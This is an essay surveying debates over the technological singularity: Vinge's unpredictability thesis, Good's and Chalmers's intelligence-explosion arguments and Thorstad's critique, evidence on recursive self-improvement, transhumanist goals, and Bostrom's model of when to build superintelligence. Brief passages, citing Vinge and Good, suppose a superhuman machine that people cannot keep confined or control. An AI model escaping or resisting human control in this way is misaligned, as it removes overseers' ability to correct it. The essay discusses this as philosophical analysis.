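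Critics pointed out that some models do not depend on who is acting. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that even a superintelligence that dominated the Earth almost certainly could not send signals faster than light, copy an unknown quantum state, or efficiently solve certain problems that computer scientists have proved intractable. He also objected to treating prediction as certainty. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but there was good reason to think it very likely. On this view, the future is unpredictable only if there is no reason to think any outcome more likely than another.

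Bostrom, another of the thirteen, argued that if many superintelligences compete, economic rationality should make parts of their behaviour predictable. Selection supports a similar inference, because the kinds that spread will come to predominate, whatever their thoughts are like. Bostrom also expected people to influence the values of the machines they built, so that the makers' values would be a guide to the world that followed, provided they made no serious mistake. That condition is hard to meet when the makers largely cannot explain how their systems work inside.

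Hanson criticized the comparison between humans facing superhumans and goldfish facing humans. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to think abstractly at all, whereas people already have general theories of logic, computation and minds. Hanson therefore expected people to understand a greater mind at least in outline, and he saw no reason why their ability to foresee the future should suddenly end.

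Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to find a tamer picture more plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person but would have extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by an enormous amount of unconscious processing. He called a milder claim "still very credible", namely that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also thought that speculation was worthwhile, and that it was a matter of life and death in a soft takeoff, meaning a transition that lasts decades. A hard takeoff, over within a few hundred hours, would leave little room for planning.

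Others rejected Hanson's approach more firmly. In July 1998 he had offered a paper that made mathematical predictions about one aspect of life after the singularity. Dan Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, replied that it began from reasonable but unsupported assumptions about how a superintelligence would be built and what would motivate it. This is a fair objection to predictions from economics, but it does not apply to predictions based on physical limits. Eugene Leitl (1998), in the same exchange, thought such forecasts dangerous because they offer "a mirage" of sensible planning. False confidence is a real risk, but people who refuse to forecast still have to act, and will do so on unexamined assumptions.

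Another participant thought Vinge's real worry was that people could not imagine the possibilities. People in 1798 could not predict 1898, but Benjamin Franklin had thought of something like cryonics. This version of the thesis is harder to refute, because nobody can list what they have failed to imagine. It is also consistent with everything on Nielsen's list, since a law of physics rules out possibilities whether or not anyone has thought of them.

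By 7 September Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He thought the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of progress could produce minds and a world that we cannot picture, but Vinge expected superhuman machines within decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Hanson read him as claiming that progress speeds up with processor speed. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran no faster, and that computers had become enormously faster over the past century without much effect on economic growth. These facts count against a simple link between speed and growth, but they come from a time when people directed the research.

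Hanson reported on his blog that Vinge later credited the economic focus of Hanson's essay on the singularity with producing "spectacular insights", though Vinge thought that weirdness crept into the later part. If economics can yield insights about the singularity, then that period is not wholly unknowable.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

The strong thesis also undermines the hopes and fears that people attach to it. If nobody can foresee anything after the singularity, nobody can foresee extinction, immortality or abundance. Vinge did not keep to the strong thesis himself. He forecast that "the human era will be ended" and that people could not keep a superhuman mind confined. He also urged people to set good initial conditions, which makes sense only if some conditions tend to lead to better results than others. The mild thesis avoids this problem, because a person can have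 grounds to expect a broad outcome without knowing how it will come about.

Nobody who plays chess worse than Deep Blue can reliably predict its moves, but the result of the game is easier to predict. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. A weak player watching the game would guess whichever move looked best, regardless of which man was playing, and would usually be wrong. The same spectator can still predict that Kasparov will win, and a loss would count against the prediction. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city cannot predict each turn but can expect to arrive.

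Both predictions depend on knowing what someone wants and that they can get it. This kind of prediction does not require the agent to be intelligent. One reader of the essay pointed out that someone who knows a thermostat is set to 20°C can confidently predict the room's temperature, but not when the heating will switch on.

Chess players can also predict when superhuman skill will not be enough to win. Leela Chess Zero, which is far stronger than any human, played games without one or two of its knights. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the program without one knight should break even in slow games against a player rated about 2600, a strong grandmaster. Without two knights it performed at a rating of only 1743, the level of a good club player. That figure comes from five games, three of them against children whose ratings were probably too low,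 and the report suggests about 2000 against established adults. A large enough material advantage therefore lets people beat a player whose moves they could not have found themselves.

These forecasts are easy partly because chess is simple. Everyone knows the goal, the rules do not change, both players see the whole board, and thousands of earlier games are available to learn from. There would be no such record for the first superintelligence, and people might be wrong about its goals. Someone who knew only that it was very capable could predict that it would tend to achieve its goals, but not whether people would survive.

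## The case for an intelligence explosion

Vinge expected minds far greater than ours to follow soon after the first superhuman machine. One reason was I. J. Good's argument that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design its own successors.

### Good's argument and its condition

Good was a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to something Good wrote in 1959, but the version people quote comes from his 1965 paper.

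An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that outdoes every person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. If it is the best machine people can build, it can build a better one, because it is better than they are at designing machines.

So far the conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition does not determine how much better the new machine will be, or whether its successor will improve on it by as much. An explosion would follow only if the improvements stayed large enough over many generations. Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow, but the famous passage gives no reason to expect the improvements to stay that large.

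Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make. Many quotations stop there, including the one at organism.earth. The full sentence, which Bostrom quotes in a book excerpt on Bookmate, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An explosion could happen without docility, but people would then still need a way to control a machine that was better than them at inventing things. Good called for such a machine to be built early, although its benefits depended on its being docile and he had not shown how to make it so.

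Good wrongly expected someone to build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021 was also wrong. Good underestimated how hard the first such machine would be to build. His mistake is little evidence of what the machine would do, because an intelligence explosion can begin only once it exists.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers thought that academics had wrongly neglected Good's argument, and he restated it so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In slightly different words, his argument is:

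1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

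A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. If machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, a premise of the argument is false, and Chalmers did not count this as a defeater. If every obstacle counted, the argument would amount to the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, though he was not sure there would be any. When he raised the possibility of a government ban at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not impose one, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

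Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people could eventually emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. The success of language models has made the expectation of human-level AI much less controversial than it was in 2010, although their developers did not need to emulate a brain.

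The step to AI+ requires a method that people can keep improving. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but people can't produce geniuses just by getting better at it. Emulating a brain more accurately would yield only a more accurate copy. Machine learning meets this requirement because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. They have done both with language models for years, so this premise also looks stronger now.

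### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers and the thesis holds, it can design a system at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, the latest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold gain as one possible threshold for superintelligence. Intelligence would grow much less if each percentage gain were half the last, falling from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%.

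| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

In the right-hand column, every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the infinite series never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

In the middle column, the thesis has to hold for only 49 generations, and Chalmers needs only one type of system for which it does. The thesis does not determine how long a generation takes. At five years each, 49 generations would take 245 years. Chalmers gets "soon after" by separately assuming that these machines would run on much faster hardware than brains. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that even enormous gains never produce a mathematical singularity unless generations shorten quickly enough for their total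 length to stay finite.

Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis itself. He expects a 10% gain in ability to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain even larger. He also points out that a fairly small difference between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains will continue over many generations. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, which the first links in such a chain would have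 to do. These criticisms are right, and they leave the thesis unsupported by its main example, but they don't show that it is false.

### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Chalmers compares people, mice and machines as if they were all on one scale. In an article on the website of the think tank IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ during a talk. Chalmers's journal article defines them, but only by comparison, and it gives no unit of intelligence.

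Chalmers answers with an argument that does not rely on general intelligence. If better programmers are proportionately better at creating systems that can program, programming ability would explode. If a large enough gain in programming also brought some gain in scientific reasoning, scientific reasoning would explode too. Chalmers accepts that nobody knows which abilities would rise together, but he finds a link with programming more plausible for science than for happiness. An explosion could therefore be uneven. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take the possibility of an explosion very seriously but accept that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general.

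Even if we replace intelligence with programming ability, what counts as "proportionate" depends on the scale. If four successive systems score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a test, each score is ten times the last. On a logarithmic scale they score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers saw that rescaling could make his argument fail, so he restricted it to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence. But those intuitions are too vague for us to distinguish a 10% gain from a 5% gain. Quantities with natural units are better, such as the time a system takes to finish a piece of research, or the number of researchers needed to do the same work in that time.

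*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a related doubt from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who wrote *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He asks why self-improvement should take off at the human level in particular. Chalmers agrees that in principle a less intelligent system could start the process if it could improve itself. The human level matters in practice because people still direct the research, and progress depends on them until a machine can do their work.

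### Machines without minds

Other philosophers have argued that machines can't think. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who doesn't understand Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table. Both concluded that a system could behave intelligently without having a mind.

Chalmers disagrees with them about minds, but his argument here doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because he stipulates that "intelligence" refers only to behaviour. A system that designs a better chip or training method has done so whether or not it understood anything, and its successor benefits either way. If a lack of understanding made a system a worse researcher, the difference would show up in its work, where anyone could test for it. However, an argument about performance cannot establish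 that superintelligent machines would be conscious or that their existence would be good in itself.

Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose raised a different objection, that no computer program can reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require AI to be the kind of program they had in mind. Dreyfus and Penrose both allowed that the brain might be some other kind of mechanism, and engineers could in principle build that instead.

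### Why growth might fade

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that growth would then keep accelerating until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim extraordinary and thinks it requires extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from the people working on them.

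Thorstad argues that the history of computer chips counts against Bostrom's assumption, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that improving a machine gets easier as the machine gets smarter. Bostrom's evidence was that systems had doubled in capacity about every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. But according to the economic research Thorstad cites, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going by spending far more on research. Once that spending is counted, Bostrom's example is evidence that improvement gets harder.

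However, harder problems do not necessarily slow progress, because each better system in Good's loop could do more research than the last. Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of an explosion already build diminishing returns into their models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, treats the growing difficulty of ideas as a parameter and finds that an explosion happens only for some values.

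It is unclear how much effort extra copies of an AI researcher would add. After Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson replied to Thorstad in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), a reader objected that identical copies would share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini gave the example of copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. In this example, each new hire from a limited pool would tend to be worse than the last, while every copy would be as good as Ava and could learn something different. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company of only Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory". Both points are plausible, and the value of extra copies probably depends on how many there are and how differently they can develop.

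Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a program's running time were eliminated and the rest stayed the same, the program would run only ten times faster. The same arithmetic applies to research. Such a limit caps the acceleration but does not prevent it, and a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. How much the limit matters depends on how much of the research cannot be sped up.

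The time experiments take may greatly limit how much intelligence can speed up progress in the physical world. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that test one idea at a time. A more intelligent agent picks better ideas, but each test takes just as long. Even an agent that always chose the best idea available needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster. Luuk built this limit into the model by assuming that intelligence could not shorten an experiment or replace several experiments with one. The result is still a serious objection to the idea that a superintelligence could master new physical technologies in a few days. The objection is weaker for AI that improves software, because many of those tests run on computers, as Luuk acknowledges.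 Some of those tests are also slow. Chan and colleagues report that a single training run can take three months or more.

Thorstad's fourth reason is that hardware faces physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes the chips harder to cool. Chalmers accepts that physics limits intelligence but sees little reason to think that the human brain is near that limit, since it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had just reached it. His reply rebuts the claim that superintelligence is impossible, but it doesn't address Thorstad's point that growth may slow long before it reaches the limit.

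Finally, Thorstad argues that performance grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey that found exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became more intelligent by the same factor.

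The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look because performance is measured in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. The other tasks do not have this problem. But the loop Good described could run on better methods that get more out of the same computers, and the survey's comparison of computing power with performance does not measure how quickly those methods would improve.

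### Sixty years without an explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper dated 30 November 2025, the management scholar Mohamed El Louadi (2025) writes that there have been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described the idea. He reports that experiments in self-improvement brought modest gains for a cycle or two, and that the gains then levelled off. People conceived every major architectural advance of 2023–2025.

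The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are weak evidence against one. Good's mechanism begins with a machine that designs machines better than people do, and for nearly all of that time machines could do very little of the design work. Similarly, the absence of a chain reaction in a lump of uranium too small to sustain one is little evidence about what a larger lump would do.

El Louadi's two graphs do not help much either. The first shows AI improving smoothly because he calculated the line from the growth in computing, using a formula that assumes smooth improvement. It could not have shown a sudden acceleration. The second compares rising research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but the best models were already scoring around 90% by 2024, so they had only about 10 points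 left to gain.

Evidence published since then has weakened his view that only people improve AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. They also describe systems that found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and an automated pipeline that wrote a paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that evidence of AI helping with research does not show that the help reinforces itself, or that the process could continue without people.

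There is little direct evidence of self-reinforcement. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies in which researchers described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Most showed that the final system was better than the initial one, but that can happen even if the procedure for making improvements never gets better. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a stricter test, in which researchers give an earlier and a later version of the procedure the same starting system and budget, then compare the resulting systems. Of the 26 studies in which researchers claimed a better procedure, only 4 included this comparison.

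This test comes close to measuring the proportionality thesis. To support the case for an explosion, researchers would have to repeat it over many generations and find that the gains did not fade. El Louadi is therefore right that nobody has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an explosion, although they think newer systems are probably getting close. But El Louadi is wrong to treat the lack of an explosion so far as a refutation of the mechanism.

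### From an argument to a rate

Defenders and critics now agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the weak one is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

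The remaining disagreement is about how fast the returns diminish. Suppose the gains shrink more gently than in the earlier table, from 10% to 5%, then 3.3%, then 2.5%, so that the gain in generation *n* is 10% divided by *n*. Good's sequence of ever better machines then continues without a ceiling on intelligence, but a hundredfold gain takes about 60 billion billion generations, compared with 49 at a constant 10%. The concept of intelligence doesn't determine which of these is closer to the truth.

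*From AGI to ASI* (2026) proposes looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would use the first few rounds of self-improvement to predict when later rounds will level off. Economists frame the question as one of returns to research effort, a number that compares how fast research labour grows with how fast new ideas get harder to find. Estimating this number requires data on what AI research costs and produces.

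## The transhumanist hope and what it depends on

Whether AI can speed up its own improvement is a factual question. Many of the first people to take it seriously also hoped the answer was yes, because they wanted things that ordinary research seemed unlikely to produce in their lifetimes.

### What transhumanists want

At a conference in 1999, Max More read out a mock letter that he later posted online as *A Letter to Mother Nature* (More, 2009). He thanked Mother Nature for language and reason, complained that she makes people age and die just as they begin to grow wise, and announced seven amendments to the human constitution. The first would let each person decide how long to live. The others would give people new senses, better memories and more refined emotions, and let them freely choose their bodily form.

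In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More argues that death is bad because it ends a person's ability to experience, create and explore, not because being dead is itself a bad condition. On this view, how bad a death is depends on what the person would otherwise have done, which is why transhumanists want extra years of health and not just a longer old age.

The best-known case against ageing is a story, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002). In Bostrom's shorter version, a dragon demands ten thousand people every evening. Nobody can kill it, so people come to see it as inevitable and find reasons to accept it. Eventually engineers build a missile that kills the dragon, and the king realises how many people would have lived if the work had begun sooner. The dragon stands for ageing, and Bostrom argues that the usual consolations about death would sound absurd if a dragon were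 doing the killing. However, the missile in the story threatens only the dragon, and the question would be harder if it might also destroy the kingdom.

Morphological freedom is More's term for the freedom to change one's body. The Daily Omnivore's *Morphological Freedom* (2013) quotes his 1993 definition, the ability "to alter bodily form at will" by means such as surgery, genetic engineering or uploading (moving a mind onto a computer). In *Morphological Freedom* (2013), Anders Sandberg treats it as a right. He argues that the rights to life and freedom are worth little without a right to one's own body, and that some people can't pursue happiness without changing theirs.

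The third part of the position is that there may be better ways of living than any now known. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom suggests that just as chimpanzees cannot understand what it is like to be human, people may be unable to picture the best lives open to more capable beings. He therefore makes the opportunity to explore such lives the central transhumanist value. He sets three conditions for this exploration: global security, technological progress and wide access.

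If nobody can imagine these lives, it is hard to know whether they would be better. *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* (Bostrom, 2013) makes the question more manageable by concentrating on health, cognition and emotion. People already value all three capacities, so they can judge the first steps towards a posthuman life. Later steps are harder to judge because, as the philosopher Russell Blackford points out in *Destiny and Desire*, radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later evaluate it. A satisfied posthuman would therefore be weak evidence that the original person had chosen well.

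### How superintelligence became the expected means

None of these aims requires AI, and More expected to begin with biotechnology. Superintelligence offered a faster way to achieve them. The biologist Aubrey de Grey coined the phrase "longevity escape velocity" in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). It describes the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so they stop getting closer to death from ageing. Someone who is 60 now might live for centuries if medicine reaches that point in 20 years, but will probably die first if it takes 60 years.

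Kurzweil expects machines to find cures for human diseases and to become part of people. Merging people with machines requires more computing power and a way to connect the brain to outside computers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the case for AI as a scientist in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would still limit it. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. They often come years after they became possible, and the same few researchers often make several of them. Amodei infers that talent limits the pace more than experiments do, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Biologists would then make 50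 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He very much doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one, because some experiments have to follow others and cells take time to grow.

CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks, because the delay in seeing its use does not show how much was due to a lack of talent and how much to a lack of data. Amodei notes that biologists had known of the natural system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use. However, they did not work out that it stores fragments of viral DNA until around 2005, after laboratories had sequenced many more genomes. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have lacked that evidence, though hindsight makes the discovery look available earlier than it was.

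Amodei also thinks people might live to 150. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his argument that this would be "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. He concedes that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, but this undermines his argument. Suppose half of a population dies at 5 and the other half at 75. Life expectancy is 40. If medicine prevents all the childhood deaths, it rises to 75, although nobody lives longer than the oldest people did before. Getting from 75 to 150 requires slowing ageing, and the twentieth-century trend is not evidence that medicine can do that.

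His other evidence is that drugs have lengthened the maximum lifespan of rats by as much as half, and that some turtles live for 200 years. These facts suggest that no general law of biology caps lifespan at the human level, but they don't show that a treatment is close. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that at Davos in January 2025, Amodei reasoned that if doubling the lifespan would take 100 years of ordinary research, AI might achieve it in five to ten. His conclusion depends on the 100-year figure, for which there is little evidence.

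Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, sets out a gentler path in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). He writes that "we are past the event horizon", but not in Vinge's sense, since he forecasts the 2030s in some detail. He mostly describes accelerating change, "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He also describes a mild form of the intelligence explosion, in which AI helps researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month. He suggests that true high-bandwidth brain–computer interfaces might exist by about 2035, that some people will choose to "plug in", and that "the merge happens slowly". He wants developers first to solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

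### A short life against a long one

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks how much risk people alive today should accept for the sake of a much longer life. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a heart patient rather than to Russian roulette. He argues that doing nothing isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

Suppose that the average person has 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and someone who faced that rate for ever would live another 1,400 years or so on average. Suppose also that superintelligence would give everyone that death rate if things went well and would kill everyone at once if they went badly. If the probability of disaster is *x*, expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. Building superintelligence now then beats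 never building it if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At that point people would be exchanging an average of 40 years for a 1-in-35 chance of 1,400.

The break-even risk depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add and on how much people care about the distant future. If it added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Economists often discount future benefits, counting each year for slightly less than the one before. In Bostrom's model, discounting at 3% a year reduces the 40 years to a present value of about 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33.

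| Expected life after success | Discount rate | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | none | 97% |
| 60 years | none | 33% |
| 1,400 years | 3% a year | 44% |

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a year's delay lowers the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and four fifths of them, or 2% of everyone, would have survived a launch at the start of it. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of only about eight months. At an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is more than nine years.

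Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until it exists and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban.

### What the sum leaves out

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive, and counting future people can reverse the answer. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk and that waiting 50 years would cut it to 5%. People alive today can expect 1,120 years with a launch now (80% of 1,400), but only about 410 with the later one, because most of them would die during the wait. People born after the launch would lose nothing from the delay, and their chance of existing would rise from 80% to 95%. If they too would live for 1,400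 years and their lives count equally, waiting is better if they would outnumber people alive now by more than about three and a half to one.

The sum also treats years of life as interchangeable between people. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give 1,400 years each to the other 3% would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Under the simple model, that launch would be worthwhile, though almost nobody would agree.

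The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient risks only their own life and can refuse the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and thinks that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for a thousand-year life. Bostrom does model some risk aversion, which lengthens the delays only modestly. But he takes the strength of that aversion from health economics, where the choices concern individual patients rather than everyone's survival.

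These are strong objections to using the sum to guide policy. Bostrom himself writes that it does not support any particular policy and that other important factors would have to count. The sum is still useful because it shows that people who care only about those now living could reasonably accept risks that would be reckless for anyone who also cares about future generations.

Finally, Bostrom's comparison assumes that medicine would make little progress without superintelligence. He accepts that an effective anti-ageing treatment from another source could justify waiting much longer for superintelligence, since fewer people would die in the meantime. How likely such a treatment is depends on the state of anti-ageing research.

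### The state of the technology

Researchers can slow ageing in mice but have not shown that they can do so in people. In 2025 a team at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, together lengthened the lives of mice by about 30%. In a 48-week trial of low-dose rapamycin in 114 people, published the same year, participants tolerated the drug well, but it did not significantly reduce the fat around their organs, which was the trial's main measure. In January 2026 the American drug regulator cleared Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming, a way of resetting some of the chemical marks of age in cells. The trial is for diseases of the optic nerve, not for ageing as a whole.

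Even a treatment that worked would take a long time to prove. Generations' *The End of Aging as We Know It* estimates that it would take 50 years or more to prove that a therapy lengthens life by half. This is reasonable for the full effect, but the first evidence could come much sooner. About 3% of 75-year-olds die each year in rich countries. If a drug halved that rate, a three-year trial with 1,000 people in each group would record about 45 deaths among those taking it and 90 among the rest, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Such a trial would show that the drug worked, but not that anyone would reach 150. Stuart Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher, told Gizmodo that people should stop claiming that any of these treatments will let everyone live to 100, 120 or 150.

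Brain implants can restore some lost abilities. In a trial at the University of California, Davis, a man with barely intelligible speech due to motor neurone disease used an implant to speak at about 32 words a minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation. About 97% of the words were correct. The company Neuralink reported 21 trial participants in January 2026, all with severe paralysis or similar conditions. These devices mostly read signals that the brain sends to muscles. Kurzweil's merger would also require them to send complex thoughts back into the brain, which no implant can do.

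Brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings in software, is further away. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. An emulation also needs more than a wiring diagram. Biologists have had one for a roundworm with 302 neurons since 1986, but still cannot fully reproduce its behaviour in software. Even a perfect emulation would preserve a person only if the mind depends on what the brain does and not on what it is made of. More reports that most transhumanists believe this, but no experiment on the copy could easily settle it, since the copy would claim to be the original either way.

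AI's clearest contribution so far is to drug discovery. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result was promising, but the drug still needed larger trials. AI had shortened the design stage without removing most of the testing. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and that the first COVID vaccines won approval in nine months because they worked so well. His argument is good for infections and some cancers but weaker for ageing, where even a large benefit takes years to show.

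### Human nature, equality and access

Some critics would object even if all these technologies worked. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that equal rights rest on a nature that all people share. He feared that people who changed that nature might claim greater rights than those who had not. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies that people and posthumans could both have dignity, since one being's dignity does not reduce another's. Max More similarly thinks that moral status should depend on qualities such as sentience and personhood, regardless of species.

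More's standard gives transhumanists a basis for rights, but it does not fully answer Fukuyama. If moral status rises with intelligence, a posthuman could use the standard to claim a higher status than humans. The reply works only if everyone above some threshold has equal status. Even then, Fukuyama's concern is partly about power, and an argument for equality wouldn't protect ordinary people from much more capable beings who rejected it.

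In *The Future of Human Nature*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a person whose parents chose their genes may be unable to see themselves as the sole author of their own life. A child can't reject chosen genes the way they could reject an upbringing. The usual reply is that nobody chooses their own genes, and that good health or a better memory would help a child with almost any plan. This reply is persuasive for preventing disease, but less so for choosing traits that suit the parents' ambitions. Habermas's objection doesn't apply to adults who change themselves, which is the main case that More and Sandberg defend.

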